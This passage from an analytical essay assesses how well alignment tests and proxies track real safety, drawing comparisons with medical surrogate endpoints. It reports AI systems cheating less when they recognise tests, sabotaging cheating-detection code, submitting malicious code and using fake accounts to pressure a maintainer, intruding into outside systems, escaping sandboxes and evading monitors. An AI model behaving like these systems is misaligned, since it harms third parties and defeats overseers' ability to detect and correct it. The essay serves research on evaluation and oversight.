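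Defenders can reply that a flaw this predictable is manageable. Gao and his co-authors chose their formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, then found that it still held at 60,000. A developer who knows the curve can stop optimizing near its peak. More data and larger reward models also reduced the problem. A language model five times larger exploited the proxy no more than the smaller one did, although the main comparison involved only two sizes.

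The closest medical precedent is the ACCORD trial, in which more patients died when doctors aimed for normal blood sugar. Unlike a doctor with a patient, a developer can go back to an earlier copy of a language model. But the ACCORD investigators could count deaths, while a developer can find the point where answers stop improving only if someone can tell good answers from bad ones. The gold models in these experiments could score any answer. When a system's work is too difficult for people to check, developers have no gold score, and the proxy score will keep rising after the answers have begun to get worse.

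### Safety scores that rise with capability

A benchmark can also mislead without anyone optimising for it. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning. Many of the safety scores correlated strongly with capability and with the computing power used to train the models. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety.

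Suppose that, across past models, each extra 10 points on a capability test came with 8 extra points on a safety test. A new model gains 20 points in capability and 18 in safety. We would expect 16 of those 18 points from the capability gain alone. Only the other 2 are evidence that safety research achieved anything, although the model's developer could truthfully announce an 18-point improvement in safety.

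Defenders can reply that the improvement may be real whatever caused it. A model that knows more will repeat fewer popular myths, and its users are better off. This is a good answer to whether a product is safer, but a poor one to what critics of alignment research want to know, which is whether researchers are solving problems that will remain as models become more capable. Ren and colleagues propose defining safety research as work on goals that researchers can separate empirically from general capability. That would make the scores more informative, but it might also exclude useful work that improves both safety and capability, such as training on human feedback.

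Complete responses in breast cancer were a poor guide to whether a treatment prevented relapses. Mild disease can make those results look good, just as general capability can make an AI system's safety scores look good. Cancer researchers discovered the problem by following patients for years and counting relapses. Safety researchers seldom have such an outcome to count, because the failures they care about most are rare or have not happened yet.

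### Tests that a model can recognise

Some patients' blood pressure rises when a doctor measures it. Doctors can get around this by having these patients wear a monitor at home, because their blood pressure doesn't depend on whether they could work out what the monitor is for. A language model can read the test, and the better it reasons, the better it can recognise that it is being tested.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of runs of one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation. A model might consider this possibility and still behave as it would have otherwise, so the figure doesn't measure how often its behaviour changed.

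Anthropic's own audit came closer to measuring an effect, using readings of the model's internal activity to look for cases where treating the situation as a test shaped a real choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company found strong signs of this in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. In the post, cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

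A small experiment suggests that a test can greatly understate cheating when a model recognises it as a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by a researcher writing as peralice, describes a task built to tempt models to cheat. In some runs the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34 per cent of the time without that sentence and 7 per cent with it. The rates for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, were 57 and 53 per cent. If Fable 5.2 always recognised the test and never mistook real work for one, the test would understate its cheating almost fivefold. The experiment took only a couple of days and used a single environment, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Fable 5.2 had a near-perfect record on most of the researcher's staged temptations, but it also cheated on an ordinary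 programming task with exploitable flaws, which suggests that the record made its behaviour look better than it was.

Even after a test, researchers can't always tell whether a model behaved well only because it knew it was being tested. In July 2026, during a hacking exercise run by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Newer models behaved better in later tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models realised they were being evaluated.

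The best defence of behaviour tests is that a failure is informative even if a pass is not. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the exercise in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model suspects a simulation.

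To see why a pass and a failure differ, suppose there is an even chance that a model has a dangerous tendency. A model with the tendency usually recognises the test and passes 90 per cent of the time, while a model without it passes 99 per cent of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is

0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99) = 48 per cent,

which is hardly any lower than before. After a failure it is 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.01) = 91 per cent. Such a test is worth running, but a developer who released every model that passed would learn almost nothing from the passes.

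Body counts in Vietnam are the closest precedent for alignment tests, since the officers who supplied the figures knew that their superiors would judge them by those figures. The comparison is limited, because the officers wanted promotion, while nobody knows whether a model wants anything from passing a test. Unlike the army, evaluators can also run the same test a thousand times, change a single sentence and examine what happens inside the model. They can correct many of the errors they notice before release, but if a model behaves well only in tests, the error will appear only in use.

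### Models trained to misbehave

In 2023 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic proposed deliberately creating "model organisms of misalignment", small examples of the failures they feared, such as a model that deceives its developers. Researchers could then study how the failure arises and which remedies work, without waiting for it to happen in a dangerous system.

Anthropic published one of the more realistic studies of this kind in November 2025. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where they knew cheating would be rewarded. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to help with code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was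 acceptable reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, although the model went on cheating.

Findings in flies often apply to people because both inherited many of the same mechanisms from a common ancestor, and natural selection preserved them. Language models are more loosely related. Most have similar designs, learn from overlapping text and are trained further with similar methods, which is a reason to expect that a finding will carry over to next year's models. But no process like natural selection preserves the mechanism behind a model's behaviour. A company can change its training methods in a single generation, after which the same misbehaviour might disappear or have a different cause.

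Just as biologists put human genes into yeast to see how far the two species resemble each other, alignment researchers can test how far the resemblance goes between models. They could repeat the 2025 experiment on models from several companies and years, and count how often the same misbehaviour appears and the same remedy works. Some encouraging evidence already comes from failures that nobody created on purpose. Järviniemi and colleagues found behaviour similar to Mythos 5's in models from other companies, so its cause probably isn't peculiar to one company's training.

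These models resemble the fly and the worm when researchers use them to find mechanisms. They are cheap, nobody gains much by making them look good, and researchers can delete them when an idea fails. But they are more like the young, healthy rodents in stroke research when used to test remedies. A remedy that removes an artificial fault from a small model could fail on a fault that a larger model developed by itself, as the stroke drugs failed in patients.

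Both comparisons break down because the systems that most worry alignment researchers don't exist yet. Biologists could check a finding from worms in human cells, and stroke researchers could run a trial in patients. Alignment researchers can check their findings on each new model, but not yet on the systems that worry them most. Defenders of model organisms can fairly reply that this is why researchers build them. If researchers wait until the real failure appears, they will have to study it for the first time in a system that may be able to resist.

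### Perplexity as a speed limit

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's (2026) summary in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The plan doesn't specify where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

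Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls prediction error (the logarithm of perplexity) an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after its first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. But it doesn't measure the effect of the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures that Kaplan used for OpenAI's models.

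| Model | Prediction error | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that prediction error hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model could do far more.

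A limit could still slow AI down. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that downloadable models with the same perplexity improved 52 per cent as fast as the best downloadable models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If that applied to the leading companies, a limit would at most halve the pace. The effect could be smaller, because companies would put more effort into whatever the limit didn't cover.

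Kaplan expects developers to respond to a limit on perplexity by turning to reinforcement learning, which might make matters worse. The Chinese commentator 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, connects this objection with Anthropic's 2025 experiment, in which a model that learned to cheat for rewards also learned to deceive. If Kaplan is right, the limit would encourage the kind of training in which that model learned to deceive.

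Companies could also game the limit by making a capable model score badly. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any word containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite on any text with such a word. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. Companies could also keep discovering better training methods without using them, then catch up quickly if the limit were lifted or one of them broke it.

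Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support the proposal. They argue that leaving out later training makes the limit incomplete but not harmful, and that companies could amend a basic standard once they had one. Pachocki had named several of the problems and wanted to use perplexity alongside other measurements, so Kaplan's figures are stronger evidence against using perplexity alone than against Pachocki's plan. Kaplan would rather use a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These cover more of what matters, but the first two depend on how a model behaves in a test. Perplexity is calculated from the raw model's predictions, before developers train it to act as an assistant, so a model's awareness of being tested is much less likely to distort it.

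The nearest precedent is progression-free survival in advanced bowel cancer, which became a worse marker of overall survival once better second-line treatments arrived. Reinforcement learning has similarly made perplexity a worse marker of what a finished model can do. Oncologists discovered the problem by comparing progression-free survival with deaths. AI companies can likewise compare perplexity with a finished model's abilities, and they can decide not to release the model. But they can't take back a training method that has leaked, and a model may be dangerous inside the company before anyone releases it.

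### Whether developers can see and reverse their errors

The critics' fourth premise was that alignment meets the conditions under which drifting towards an easier problem is harmful. The historical cases suggest that the two most important conditions are whether people eventually observe the target and whether they can survive and reverse their mistakes. The incidents of 2026 are the best evidence on both.

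So far, people have noticed serious errors and survived them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of AISI's 43 runs. AISI (2026) says the malicious code caused no real-world harm, and that it has since improved its security and monitoring. In another AISI test, which a mistake had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the testing system. This set off a security alert, and AISI found no damage. Developers can also stop work, as OpenAI says it did in September when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain it.

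But people have sometimes noticed problems late. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been wrongly told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases. The fourth dated from January, and the company found it only after discovering in August that the search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic therefore took about seven months to find an intrusion in its own records that the model had made no known effort to hide. A wider search, through about 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious.

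Newer models may also be getting better at evading monitors. In a simulation with weak protections, AISI asked models to escape from a sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI also tested a version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

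Monitoring a model by reading its reasoning works only if the model writes that reasoning down. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without showing any working. The previous best for a model working this way was problems that would take about 6 minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

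This evidence supports the fourth premise more as a forecast than as a description of present systems. Developers in 2026 could usually find an error in their records and withdraw or retrain the model that made it. Cardiologists could do much the same once they had the results of the heartbeat trial, but getting those results took years because the deaths looked like ordinary heart disease. The comparison would be more worrying if a future model could also make its errors look ordinary, or could act outside its developer's systems before anyone read the transcript.
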